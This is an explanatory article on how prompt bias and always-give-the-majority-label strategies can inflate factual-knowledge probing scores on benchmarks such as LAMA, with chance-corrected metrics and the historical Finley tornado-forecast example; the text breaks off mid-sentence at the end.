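# How always giving the answer a prompt favours can raise scores on tests of what language models know

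## How benchmarks test which facts a language model knows

Knowledge probing tests which facts a language model knows by asking for them one at a time and counting the correct answers. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Much of that text states facts, so the model can often complete "The capital of France is ..." with "Paris". The share of such sentences it completes correctly seems like a fair measure of how much it has learned about the world.

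A model can score well on this measure without knowing the facts being tested. Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 1,000 people, 600 of whom were born in Paris. A model that answers "Paris" every time scores 60%. A model can follow this constant-answer strategy without being designed to, because the wording of a question can by itself make one answer more probable than the others.

Researchers first measured the effect on BERT, which Google released in 2018, and on its close relatives. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and BERT-large has 340 million, far fewer than later models. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gave 22 models the same test of factual knowledge. BERT-base got 18.4% right, while Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model that is itself long out of date, got 66.9%. The percentages below are therefore little guide to what current systems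 know, but they matter because researchers developed the test format, and their doubts about it, while working with these early models.

### Turning a fact into a sentence with a gap

These tests treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence). The relation is the type of fact, and the object is the answer. Wikidata, an open database and sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts in roughly this form. A user gives the identifiers of the subject and the relation, and the database returns the object, or nothing if it has no entry. A language model has no such identifiers, so a tester has to ask in ordinary words, and the model always ranks some word highest, whether or not the fact was in its training data.

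Each prompt comes from a template with one slot for the subject and one for the object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". The tester writes a name like "Dante" in the first slot and leaves the second blank. Within a relation, only the name changes from one prompt to the next. The possible answers (Florence, Paris, London and so on) are the relation's labels.

How a model fills the blank depends on its type. BERT is a masked language model, trained to restore randomly hidden words using the words on both sides, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence. Models such as GPT and Llama predict each next piece of text from what precedes it, so they are suited to continuing a text but not to filling a blank in the middle.

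Some testers drop the awkward prompts. As *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains, left-to-right models such as GPT-2 are tested only on prompts whose blank comes last. Others reword the prompts. To test Llama 2, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, changed "[X] plays in [Y] position" to "[X] plays in the position of [Y]". Wiland and colleagues used no blank. They wrote out a complete sentence for every candidate answer and counted the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, which works for both left-to-right and masked models.

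### The LAMA benchmark

Later tests follow the design of LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* LAMA draws on four sources, but most later work uses only the T-REx part, named after a dataset that matches Wikidata facts with Wikipedia sentences. This part has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, each with one hand-written template and at most 1,000 facts.

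The 41 relations differ in how subjects and objects pair up. Two are one-to-one, like "capital of". In 23, many subjects can share an object, as with place of birth. The other 16 are many-to-many, like "shares a border with". BERT-base scored 68.0% on the one-to-one relations, 32.4% where many subjects share an object, and 24.7% on the many-to-many ones. The grouping matters because always giving the same answer doesn't help when that answer is right for only one subject.

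Every answer in LAMA is a single token, the unit in which a model handles text, which can be a whole word or a fragment. Petroni and colleagues excluded longer answers because generating them involves extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. This rule narrows what the test can cover. One version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, and Wiland and colleagues calculated that the rule would exclude 32% of the names of UN member countries for that version. Petroni and colleagues also had all their models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since a model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong answers to rank below the right one.

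One fact in T-REx is that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. The template turns it into "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ...", and BERT-large assigns a probability to every token on the list. Petroni and colleagues printed the top five as logarithms. If those are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna. Rome is slightly ahead before rounding, so the model's answer is Rome and the question scores 0. If Florence had been slightly ahead, it would have scored 1. All five candidates are Italian cities, so something about the name evidently influenced the prediction, but this measure, called precision at one, gives credit only when the correct answer ranks first.

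Studies differ in how they score questions with several true answers. Petroni and colleagues describe removing the other correct answers from the candidates before ranking them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, accepted only one answer per question on the same data. Wiland and colleagues list accepting only one answer among LAMA's faults. For example, if the listed neighbour of Germany is Poland, "Denmark" is marked wrong.

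The zeros and ones then become a single figure in two steps. First comes the share of correct answers within each relation, then the plain average of those shares:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\text{correct answers in } r}{\text{questions in } r}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of relations. A small relation thus counts as much as a large one, and this can change the result a great deal. BERT-base got 73.9% on the 234 questions about what a city is the capital of, and 2.8% on the 996 about which countries maintain diplomatic relations. In a benchmark of just these two relations, the average over relations would be about 38%. Pooling all 1,230 questions would give about 16%.

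### Choosing from every word or from a list

In the original set-up, the model can answer with any of the 21,000 tokens, including words that could not be right. Asked where *The Sharon Cuneta Show* was created, BERT-large ranked Manila first and the correct answer, Philippines, second, followed by February and December. The template, "... was created in ...", doesn't specify that the answer should be a country. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) found the same problem in a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, which completed "was born in" with years.

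To fix this, they gave each relation a list of candidates of the right type, taken from the objects that occur in that relation, and counted only the most probable candidate on the list. They call this typed querying, and the original procedure untyped querying. Typed querying does not change the model or its probabilities. A list of countries excludes Manila and the two months, so Philippines becomes the most probable candidate.

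This is why papers report different scores for what look like identical experiments. With LAMA's hand-written prompts, BERT-base gets 31.1% in Petroni and colleagues' untyped test and 37.1% in Xu and colleagues' typed test. The typed test adds six points without any additional facts in the model, because it also counts questions on which the right label was the most probable one of its kind but ranked below some word of another kind. Comparing scores from two papers therefore means little without checking how each queried the model.

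Typed querying is arguably the better test of knowledge, since it no longer penalises a model for misreading what sort of word the blank calls for. But when the list contains only cities, the model does not have to recognise that the question is about a city. It only has to prefer one city to the others, which it may do with or without knowing the fact being tested.

### Why researchers read the score as a lower bound

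Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as completing the sentence correctly. They saw that the result depends on the template, and that for some relations a different wording did better. They therefore argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what the model knows, since the model may know facts that the chosen wording fails to bring out.

There is good evidence that a prompt's wording can make a model give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant information. When Jiang and colleagues gave BERT the prompt "DirectX is developed by ...", it ranked Intel above the correct answer, Microsoft. With the wording "... released the DirectX", Microsoft came first. The problem is more severe with LAMA's citizenship template, "[X] is [Y] citizen", for which the accepted answers are names of countries. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT-base filled the gap with "Danish", which is factually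 wrong but fits the grammar better than the expected answer, "Norway". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 0.00% for this template with BERT-large. That score does not show that the model had no information about anyone's nationality.

On this reading, any prompt that scores higher brings the estimate closer to the truth. Jiang and colleagues raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding new prompts automatically and combining them, and called the result a tighter lower bound. But Cao and colleagues report a score of 43.58% on citizenship with the prompt "[X] returned to [Y]", which does not mention citizenship. It is hard to see why that wording would be so much better at bringing out knowledge of people's citizenship.

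The trouble is that a score can be wrong in both directions. Let $K$ be the share of the tested facts that the model knows, $h$ the share that it knows but the prompt fails to bring out, and $g$ the share that it gets right without knowing them. Then

$$\text{score} = K - h + g.$$

The score is a lower bound on $K$ only if $g$ is no larger than $h$. The argument from imperfect templates shows that $h$ is above zero, but it doesn't show how large $g$ is. Calling the score a lower bound therefore assumes that correct guesses are rare enough to ignore.

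Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, stated this assumption explicitly. Knowing some facts of a relation must not help anyone to predict the others, so knowing that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues found that this fails over a whole relation, even though it sounds obvious for a single pair of people. A few labels may account for a large part of the answers, and someone who has seen enough birthplaces knows which cities are likely answers. Petroni and colleagues had also been cautious on this point. They wrote that BERT-large's good results did not mean that it succeeded "for the right reasons", because it might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

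Researchers still raise this concern years after BERT. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) still favours fill-in sentences over question-and-answer tests, arguing that fill-in sentences keep fluency and style from affecting the measurement. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) warns that models may rely on statistical shortcuts, including prompt bias, instead of stored facts.

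### LAMA-UHN and the clue in the name

The first kind of guessing that researchers removed from LAMA was guessing from the subject's name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with two answers from BERT-base. The model correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but Jean is a typical French name. It gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname.

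To see how much such guesses contributed, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA without the questions whose subject's name gives the answer away. The first of their two filters deleted every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". It removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter, for questions about people, used BERT's own associations with their names. For Jean Marais, the researchers asked the model in which language "Jean" is a common name, then did the same for "Marais", and deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three for either. For birthplaces and nationalities, they asked about cities and countries instead. About 27,100 of the roughly 34,000 facts in the T-REx part remained.

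BERT-base dropped from 31.1% to 21.8% on this part. For place of birth it went from 21.1% to 9.8%, and for native language from 72.2% to 45.8%. The filters also remove facts that the model may really have known, so the scores could have dropped because the remaining questions are harder, for instance because they concern more obscure people. Poerner and colleagues also tested a variant of BERT that cannot use spelling as a clue, because it receives a vector computed from the subject's place in Wikipedia instead of the subject's name. On T-REx and a smaller set of biographical facts together, this variant went from 29.1% to 28.2%, while ordinary BERT-base went from 29.2% to 20.2%. If the remaining questions were much harder, both scores should have fallen substantially, so most of BERT's loss probably comes from the missing name clues.

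Both filters remove questions whose answers can be guessed from the subject's name. A model that ignores the name and always gives the relation's most common label can still answer some of the remaining questions correctly.

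## What a constant answer scores, and which measures discount it

For a single relation, let $q(y)$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is the label $y$. These shares form the relation's answer distribution. A model that always answers $y$ has an accuracy of exactly $q(y)$, so the best constant answer is the majority label, the one with the largest share.

A model has no access to $q$, but it still gives some labels higher probability than others when the prompt names no real subject. To measure this, researchers replace the subject's name with a meaningless token and record the probability $b(y)$ that the model gives to each label. This distribution is the prompt bias, and its most probable label is the favoured label.

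Xu and colleagues considered two ways of answering from the prompt bias alone. One is to give the favoured label every time, which scores

$$q(y^*), \quad \text{where } y^* = \arg\max_y b(y).$$

The other is to draw each answer at random with the probabilities in $b$. A question whose answer is $y$ then comes out right with probability $b(y)$, and such questions make up a share $q(y)$ of the total, so the expected score is

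$$\sum_y b(y)\,q(y).$$

This sum is a weighted average of the shares $q(y)$, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Both strategies therefore have the same maximum, $\max_y q(y)$.

For their experiments Xu and colleagues chose the constant answer, because it scored higher in practice. That need not happen. Take a birthplace relation with four labels, where 60% of the correct answers are Paris, 20% London, 15% Rome and 5% Vienna, and compare three prompts:

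| Prompt bias (Paris, London, Rome, Vienna) | Always the favoured label | Answers drawn from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 60% | 38% |
| 60%, 20%, 15%, 5% | 60% | 42.5% |
| 10%, 20%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 14.5% |

The first prompt makes the model favour Paris only moderately, yet the constant answer scores the full 60%. It would score the same if Paris were only slightly ahead of London, because only the order of the labels matters. The last prompt produces a bias as strong as the second prompt's, but towards a rare label. The constant answer then scores 5%, less than the 25% expected from picking one of the four labels uniformly at random. A strong prompt bias therefore inflates a score only if it favours a label that is common in the dataset. If all $k$ labels are equally common, every constant answer scores $1/k$.

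In an untyped test, the favoured word may not be a label. If it is a year and the correct answers are cities, $q$ is zero and the constant answer scores zero.

### Three constants to compare a model with

LAMA's overall score is an average over 41 relations, so a model that gives one constant answer per relation can score at most the average share of questions answered by each relation's most common label. Zhong and colleagues put this maximum at 22.0%, and Cao and colleagues, counting separately, at 22.04%. Cao and colleagues also report that a relation's five most common labels cover 48% of its questions on average.

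Reaching 22.0% requires looking at the test's answers to find the majority label. The figure describes the dataset and is an upper limit for anyone who answers without reading the subject.

A fairer baseline takes its constant answer from other data. Zhong and colleagues used a set of Wikidata facts that other researchers had collected for tuning prompts, none of which appear in LAMA. They found the most common label for each relation in that set and gave it as the answer to every LAMA question about that relation. This scored 17.3% overall. In relations where many subjects share an object, it scored 23.2%, close to the 23.9% maximum for a constant answer. In many-to-many relations it scored only 11.0% out of a possible 22.0%, because the most common label often differs between the two datasets. For the relation "member of", for example, the most common label in the tuning data is right for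 just 2.2% of LAMA's questions.

Finding the label a prompt favours requires only the prompt and the model, with no data about answers. With BERT-base, always giving that label scores between about 5% and 16% on LAMA, depending on how researchers produced the prompts. This is the constant that matters for judging whether a model's score is inflated, because the model actually favours it. The other two constants show how much a model could gain by always giving the same answer.

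BERT-base scores 31.1% with hand-written prompts, only 9.1 points above the 22.0% that a constant answer gets. Its lead is largest on the two one-to-one relations, where it scores 68.0% and a constant answer scores 1.8%. The lead is 8.5 points on relations where many subjects share an object, and 2.7 points on many-to-many relations. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, BERT-base scores 21.8% with the same prompts, less than the 23.8% from always giving each relation's majority label.

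The ceiling for constant answers is higher on LAMA-UHN than on the full benchmark, probably because LAMA-UHN leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from a name, and those answers tend to vary with the name. Removing most of the questions about manufacturers, for example, removes many different companies from the answers but leaves the answers for other relations as unevenly distributed as before.

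The ceiling also applies only to guesses that ignore the subject. Zhong and colleagues used the same tuning data to fit a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. The classifier contained no language model, but it scored 24.6% on LAMA, more than any set of constant answers can. It scored 59.6% on "member of", apparently by learning to answer "FIFA" for any subject with "football" in its name.

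### Why most of LAMA's places are in Antarctica

The average is 22%, but relations differ widely. For each relation, the table shows the share of questions for which a single label is correct, alongside BERT-base's score. Both figures come from Zhong and colleagues' results.

| Relation | Label | Questions it answers | BERT-base, hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| continent | Antarctica | 72.3% | 25.4% |
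| native language | French | 60.1% | 72.2% |
| genre | jazz | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| position played | midfielder | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| position held | bishop | 27.3% | 8.0% |
| instrument | piano | 22.8% | 7.6% |

Of these six relations, BERT-base beats the constant only on native language. Its scores near zero are probably partly due to the untyped test, so they understate what the model had learned about musicians and footballers. But they show how much a prompt could raise scores here just by pushing the model towards the right word.

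Xu and colleagues write that "jazz" is the correct answer to over 70% of the questions in the genre relation, but Zhong and colleagues' results imply about 55%. The lower figure fits better with the score of one automatically generated prompt, which made BERT-base answer "jazz" to more than 95% of the genre questions and scored 55.3%. If "jazz" were the correct answer to 70% of them, that prompt would have scored at least 65%.

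Antarctica's 72% is the strangest entry, since one wouldn't expect most of the places in a general knowledge test to be there. Wiland and colleagues trace it to the way the dataset samples Wikidata. A random draw gives an uninhabited islet the same chance as France, and Wikidata has entries for many islets. The subjects of the continent relation include Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both close to the Antarctic coast. The answer distribution thus reflects how many named places Wikidata lists for each continent, and has little to do with how often people write about those places.

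This is a problem for anyone who tunes a prompt on Wikidata facts, because the tuning data is skewed in the same way. The naive Bayes classifier, trained on such data, placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica. That was a sensible guess for a place drawn at random from Wikidata but would be absurd for one that somebody actually asks about.

### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters ran into the problem of the constant answer in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent that spring issuing tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. For each district he stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes. He then published the percentage of forecasts that had come true, which was above 95%. Pooled over the three months, the results were these:

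| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat predicting a tornado and predicting no tornado as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

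The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a remedy that November. He treated the forecasts as a mixture, some from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone guessing at random. The score is the infallible forecaster's share in the mixture that reproduces the four numbers in the table, and it equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley had forecast a tornado on 54.9% of the occasions when one occurred and on 2.6% of those when none did, so his score was 0.523. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado has no hits and no false alarms, and scores 0.

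The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published two more measures, which gave Finley 0.142 (1885) and 0.355 (1888). Doolittle had little faith in the second. He thought it was a mistake to combine different kinds of forecasts in one percentage, and wrote that removing the effect of chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

Finley's forecasts were nonetheless better than guesses. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that if 100 tornado warnings were issued at random among the 2,803 forecasts, about two would coincide with a tornado. Finley had 28. His accuracy was lower than that of the constant answer because his 72 false alarms lost more correct forecasts than his 28 hits gained.

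### Four measures under which a constant answer gains nothing

People have had to repeat the warning ever since. In September 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* gave the example of a condition that 5% of medical notes mention. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Most of the measures that evaluators now recommend instead of accuracy date from the 1880s and have since been renamed.

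They are easiest to compare on an example. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and "no" is the correct answer to 900 of them. A model answers as follows:

| | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 60 | 60 |
| Model answers "no" | 40 | 840 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The model is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a model that always answers "no".

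Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label's questions. The model gets 60 of the 100 "yes" questions right and 840 of the 900 "no" questions, so its balanced accuracy is $(0.600 + 0.933)/2 = 0.77$. The constant "no" gets none of the "yes" questions right and all of the "no" questions, so it scores 0.50. With $k$ labels, any constant answer scores $1/k$, however common its label is. For two labels, doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives Peirce's index, which statisticians now call Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between automated judges, which are models that grade other models' output. They too derive it from Youden's J.

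Macro-averaged F1 also treats each label separately, taking the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) and recall (how many of that label's questions it gets right). For "yes", the model's precision is 60/120 and its recall is 60/100, so F1 is 0.55. For "no", F1 is 0.94, so the macro average is 0.74. Always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0.95 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so the macro average is 0.47.

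Cohen's kappa compares the accuracy $p_o$ with the accuracy $p_e$ that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_y p(y)\,q(y).$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $y$. Chance means shuffling the model's answers among the questions, which preserves how often each answer appears but removes any connection to the questions. The model above answers "yes" 12% of the time, so $p_e = 0.12 \times 0.10 + 0.88 \times 0.90 = 0.804$ and $\kappa = 0.096/0.196 = 0.49$. For a constant answer, $p$ is 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, so $p_e$ equals $q$ for that label. The accuracy is also $q$ for that label, so kappa is 0. With two labels, kappa is Doolittle's formula of 1888.

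The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong ones,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

In the example, this measure is $48{,}000/97{,}488 = 0.49$. Doolittle proposed its square in 1885. A constant answer never varies, so it cannot correlate with anything. Both the numerator and the denominator are then zero, and evaluators set the result to 0 by convention.

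These corrections have drawbacks, which show when fewer questions have the answer "yes". Suppose the same model takes a test with 10 "yes" and 990 "no" questions, and still gets 60.0% of the "yes" questions and 93.3% of the "no" questions right.

| Measure | Always "no" (10% "yes") | The model (10% "yes") | The model (1% "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
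| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Balanced accuracy is still 0.77, because the model does as well on each kind of question as before. But 66 of its 72 "yes" answers are now wrong, and the score doesn't show this. The measure is also sensitive to rare labels. In LAMA's genre relation, a genre that was the right answer only once would count as much as jazz, which was the answer to roughly 500 questions, so one lucky guess could noticeably change the result.

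Kappa and MCC do register the false alarms, but they also depend on the test's distribution of answers. Their fall from 0.49 reflects the new test as much as the model, so values from datasets with different answer distributions are hard to compare. Kappa can even rise when a model makes more mistakes. If a model gets every question wrong and its errors split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa is −1, and adding more errors of one kind brings it closer to 0. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists this as a defect of both measures.

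Macro F1 is the weakest of the four measures for discounting a constant answer, because the score it gives one depends on the dataset. With $k$ labels and a majority share of $q$, always giving the majority label scores $2q/(k(1+q))$. *PROTMODERNBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for protein sequences, reports that always giving the most common label in the training data scored a macro F1 between 0.47 and 0.49 on a skewed two-label task and 0.05 on a ten-label task. A reader therefore cannot tell from a macro F1 of 0.5 alone whether the result is nearly worthless or rather good.

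None of these measures is clearly the right choice. *ReCon* (2026), a test of how well language models judge compliance with cybersecurity rules, reports accuracy, kappa, MCC and balanced accuracy side by side because its labels are very unevenly distributed. The German climatologist Köppen, who also took part in the debate over Finley, would have gone further and printed the whole table. According to Murphy, he thought that expressing the worth of a forecast in one number was "almost as impossible as to estimate the value of a person".

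### A baseline from the model's own habits

The chance term in kappa is useful by itself. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested whether models that take audio input recognise a speaker's emotion, and printed $\sum_y p(y)q(y)$ next to every score. This is the formula for answers drawn from the prompt bias, except that $p$ is how often the model gave each label during the test, not its preference in a prompt without a subject. How often the model gives each label cannot account for the difference between its score and this baseline.

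Chen and colleagues call the case in which $p$ equals $q$ the "Bayes-optimal random baseline". The name is misleading, since a constant answer does at least as well. When the two distributions match, the baseline becomes

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\le\; \max_y q(y) \cdot \sum_y q(y) \;=\; \max_y q(y),$$

with equality only if all the labels that occur are equally common. In the birthplace example a guesser who names each city exactly as often as it is correct scores 42.5%, while one who always says Paris scores 60%. On the yes/no test with 90% "no", the figures are 82% and 90%. Matching the frequencies looks more like knowledge, but it wastes guesses on rare labels.

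The choice of baseline can determine what an experiment appears to show. In one part of Chen and colleagues' test, where the recordings contain only sounds such as laughter and sighs, five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%. If they had given the same mix of answers without regard to the recordings, they would have scored between 9.3% and 12.6%, so each model was using some information from the sound. But all five scored below the 32.6% they would have got by always naming the most common emotion.

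The own-frequency baseline also can't show how carefully a model read the texts, if at all, when they all have the same correct label. In another part of the test, every text is emotionally neutral, so "neutral" is always the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% there, and its baseline was also 96.6%. With only one correct label, the two figures are always equal.

Like the audio models, Finley's forecasts scored between the two baselines. He was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% if his forecasts had been shuffled among the districts and days, and 98.2% if he had always forecast no tornado. His forecasts were still more useful than that constant answer to someone deciding when to take shelter. Similarly, BERT-base scored 21.8% on LAMA-UHN, below the 23.8% for majority labels, but it may have been right about subjects for which the majority label is wrong, so its lower score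 does not show that it lacked the facts.

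## How a prompt comes to favour one answer

A model can follow the constant-answer strategy only if its prompt makes one label more probable than the others before a subject is filled in. Researchers look for that label with a prompt-only query. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this on LAMA's religion template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". They replace the subject with the mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in BERT's training, and leave the answer blank as usual, so the sentence has two gaps. They ignore BERT's predictions for the first gap and record the probability of each candidate label for the second. BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%.

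The same model also answers "Christian" when the subject is Afghanistan. It answers "Intel" when asked who developed Apple's iChat and who developed Adobe's Digital Negative, and BERT gave the same wrong answer for Microsoft's DirectX.

Grammar may explain part of the preference for "Christian". The accepted answers in the religion relation include both "Muslim" and "Islam", but an adjective fits better than a noun before "religion". "Islam" is therefore at a disadvantage whatever the model has learned about religions.

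The result can also depend on the meaningless token that replaces the subject. Llama 2 has no mask token, so Xu and colleagues used "N/A" instead. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) replaced each token of the subject's name with a mask token to keep the sentence the same length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that masking the subject may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

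They also write that the output should ideally be uniform, since the query contains no information about the subject. That is debatable, because someone guessing an unknown person's religion would do well to favour the common ones, and a model trained on text about real people could reasonably do the same. An uneven output isn't a mistake in itself, but it becomes a problem when a test counts the resulting guesses as knowledge.

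### Measuring the strength of the preference

Xu and colleagues measure prompt bias as the distance between the prompt-only output $b$ and a uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of $k$ labels a probability of $1/k$. Their distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(b\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(u\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+u).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

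$$D(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{r(y)},$$

which is zero if $p$ and $r$ are identical and grows as they move apart. KL divergence becomes infinite if $r$ rules out a label that $p$ allows, and its value changes if $p$ and $r$ trade places. Comparing both distributions with their average $m$ avoids both problems.

With four possible birthplaces and logarithms to base 2, the measure gives these values:

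| Prompt bias (Paris, London, Rome, Vienna) | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 60%, 20%, 15%, 5% | 0.12 |
| 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | 0.34 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.55 |

The divergence measures how strongly a prompt favours a label, not whether that label is often correct. Its maximum rises with the number of labels, from 0.55 with four to 0.96 with a hundred, so an average over relations combines slightly different scales.

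The bias, averaged over LAMA's 41 relations, reaches 0.6 for the most heavily tuned prompts. For RoBERTa-large, a model closely related to BERT, it is between 0.55 and 0.58 for every kind of prompt. BERT-large shows more bias than BERT-base, especially with human-written prompts and prompts that closely resemble them. Xu and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the measure cannot exceed 0.69, so 0.6 is close to the maximum.

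Wang and colleagues used entropy instead. They took the ten highest-scoring words in the prompt-only output, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and calculated

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i.$$

Their formula has a base-2 logarithm, but their maximum of about 2.305 fits a natural logarithm. Lower values mean more bias. LAMA's hand-written prompts average 2.08, about the same as an even choice among eight words. Prompts from P-tuning, which tunes them on example facts, average 1.75, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than six words. Both studies thus find the strongest bias in automatically tuned prompts.

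### Whether the preference shows in real answers

A prompt's preference without a subject would matter little if it disappeared once a subject was named. Cao and colleagues tested this with BERT-large on a dataset in which every label of a relation is correct equally often. For each relation, they compared the prompt-only distribution with how often the model gave each label when the questions named a subject. A model that knew every answer would give all labels equally often, whatever the prompt favoured. For each of the three kinds of prompt they tried, the two distributions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

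Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", meaning that the model draws from the answers the prompt favours, with a moderate influence from the subject. They conclude that the prompt dominates the predictions, which is a strong claim given that a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in how often the model gives each label. They also found low correlations for some relations, mainly because the subject affects what type of answer the model gives.

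For each question, Wang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked the correct answer when the prompt included the subject and when it did not. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.26 for hand-written prompts and between 0.37 and 0.43 for tuned ones. On questions that the model got wrong, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.48 for tuned prompts but stayed at 0.26 for hand-written ones. The prompt's preference is therefore a better predictor of which labels a model will overuse than of the result on a particular question, and it seems to cause more of the errors with tuned prompts than with hand-written ones.

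### Four kinds of prompt

Most of the evidence concerns four kinds of prompt. The table shows what each looks like for the citizenship relation and gives BERT-base's overall LAMA scores in Zhong and colleagues' untyped test.

| Kind | Citizenship prompt | LAMA score |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | [X] is [Y] citizen | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | [X] is a citizen of [Y] | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [Y] | 42.2% |
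| OptiPrompt | [X], five vectors that match no words, [Y] | 47.6% |

The manual prompts are LAMA's own templates. They were not tuned on any answers, so their bias must come from their wording and from what the model learned in training.

Jiang and colleagues built a collection of prompts called LPAQA. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and took the words connecting them as a new prompt. They also paraphrased prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. For each relation, they kept up to 40 candidates per method, tested them on facts from Wikidata that are not in LAMA, and ranked them by accuracy.

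*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) builds prompts that don't have to make sense. It starts with a row of mask tokens between the subject and the blank, then replaces them one at a time. For each replacement, it uses the model's gradients to quickly estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the correct answers. It then tries the most promising words and keeps the best one. Zhong and colleagues tested versions with five words chosen this way.

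A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base. OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, replaces the prompt's words with vectors and adjusts their numbers directly by gradient descent, leaving the model unchanged. With five vectors, it can adjust 3,840 numbers per relation. Starting the search from the manual prompt's vectors instead of random ones raises the score to 48.6%.

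### Why a search finds the majority label

Suppose the answer is "jazz" for 55% of a relation's tuning facts. A prompt that brings out real knowledge of 30% of the facts will score lower than one that makes the model answer "jazz" every time. Jiang and colleagues noticed this skew, so they also reported balanced accuracy, on which always giving the majority label scores only 2.2%. But they still chose their prompts by ordinary accuracy, which favours prompts that make the model give the majority label.

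AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt maximise the probability of the correct answers instead of counting hits, but the incentive is similar. Let $q'$ be the answer distribution of the tuning facts. If a prompt makes the model ignore the subject, the quantity that the search tries to minimise is

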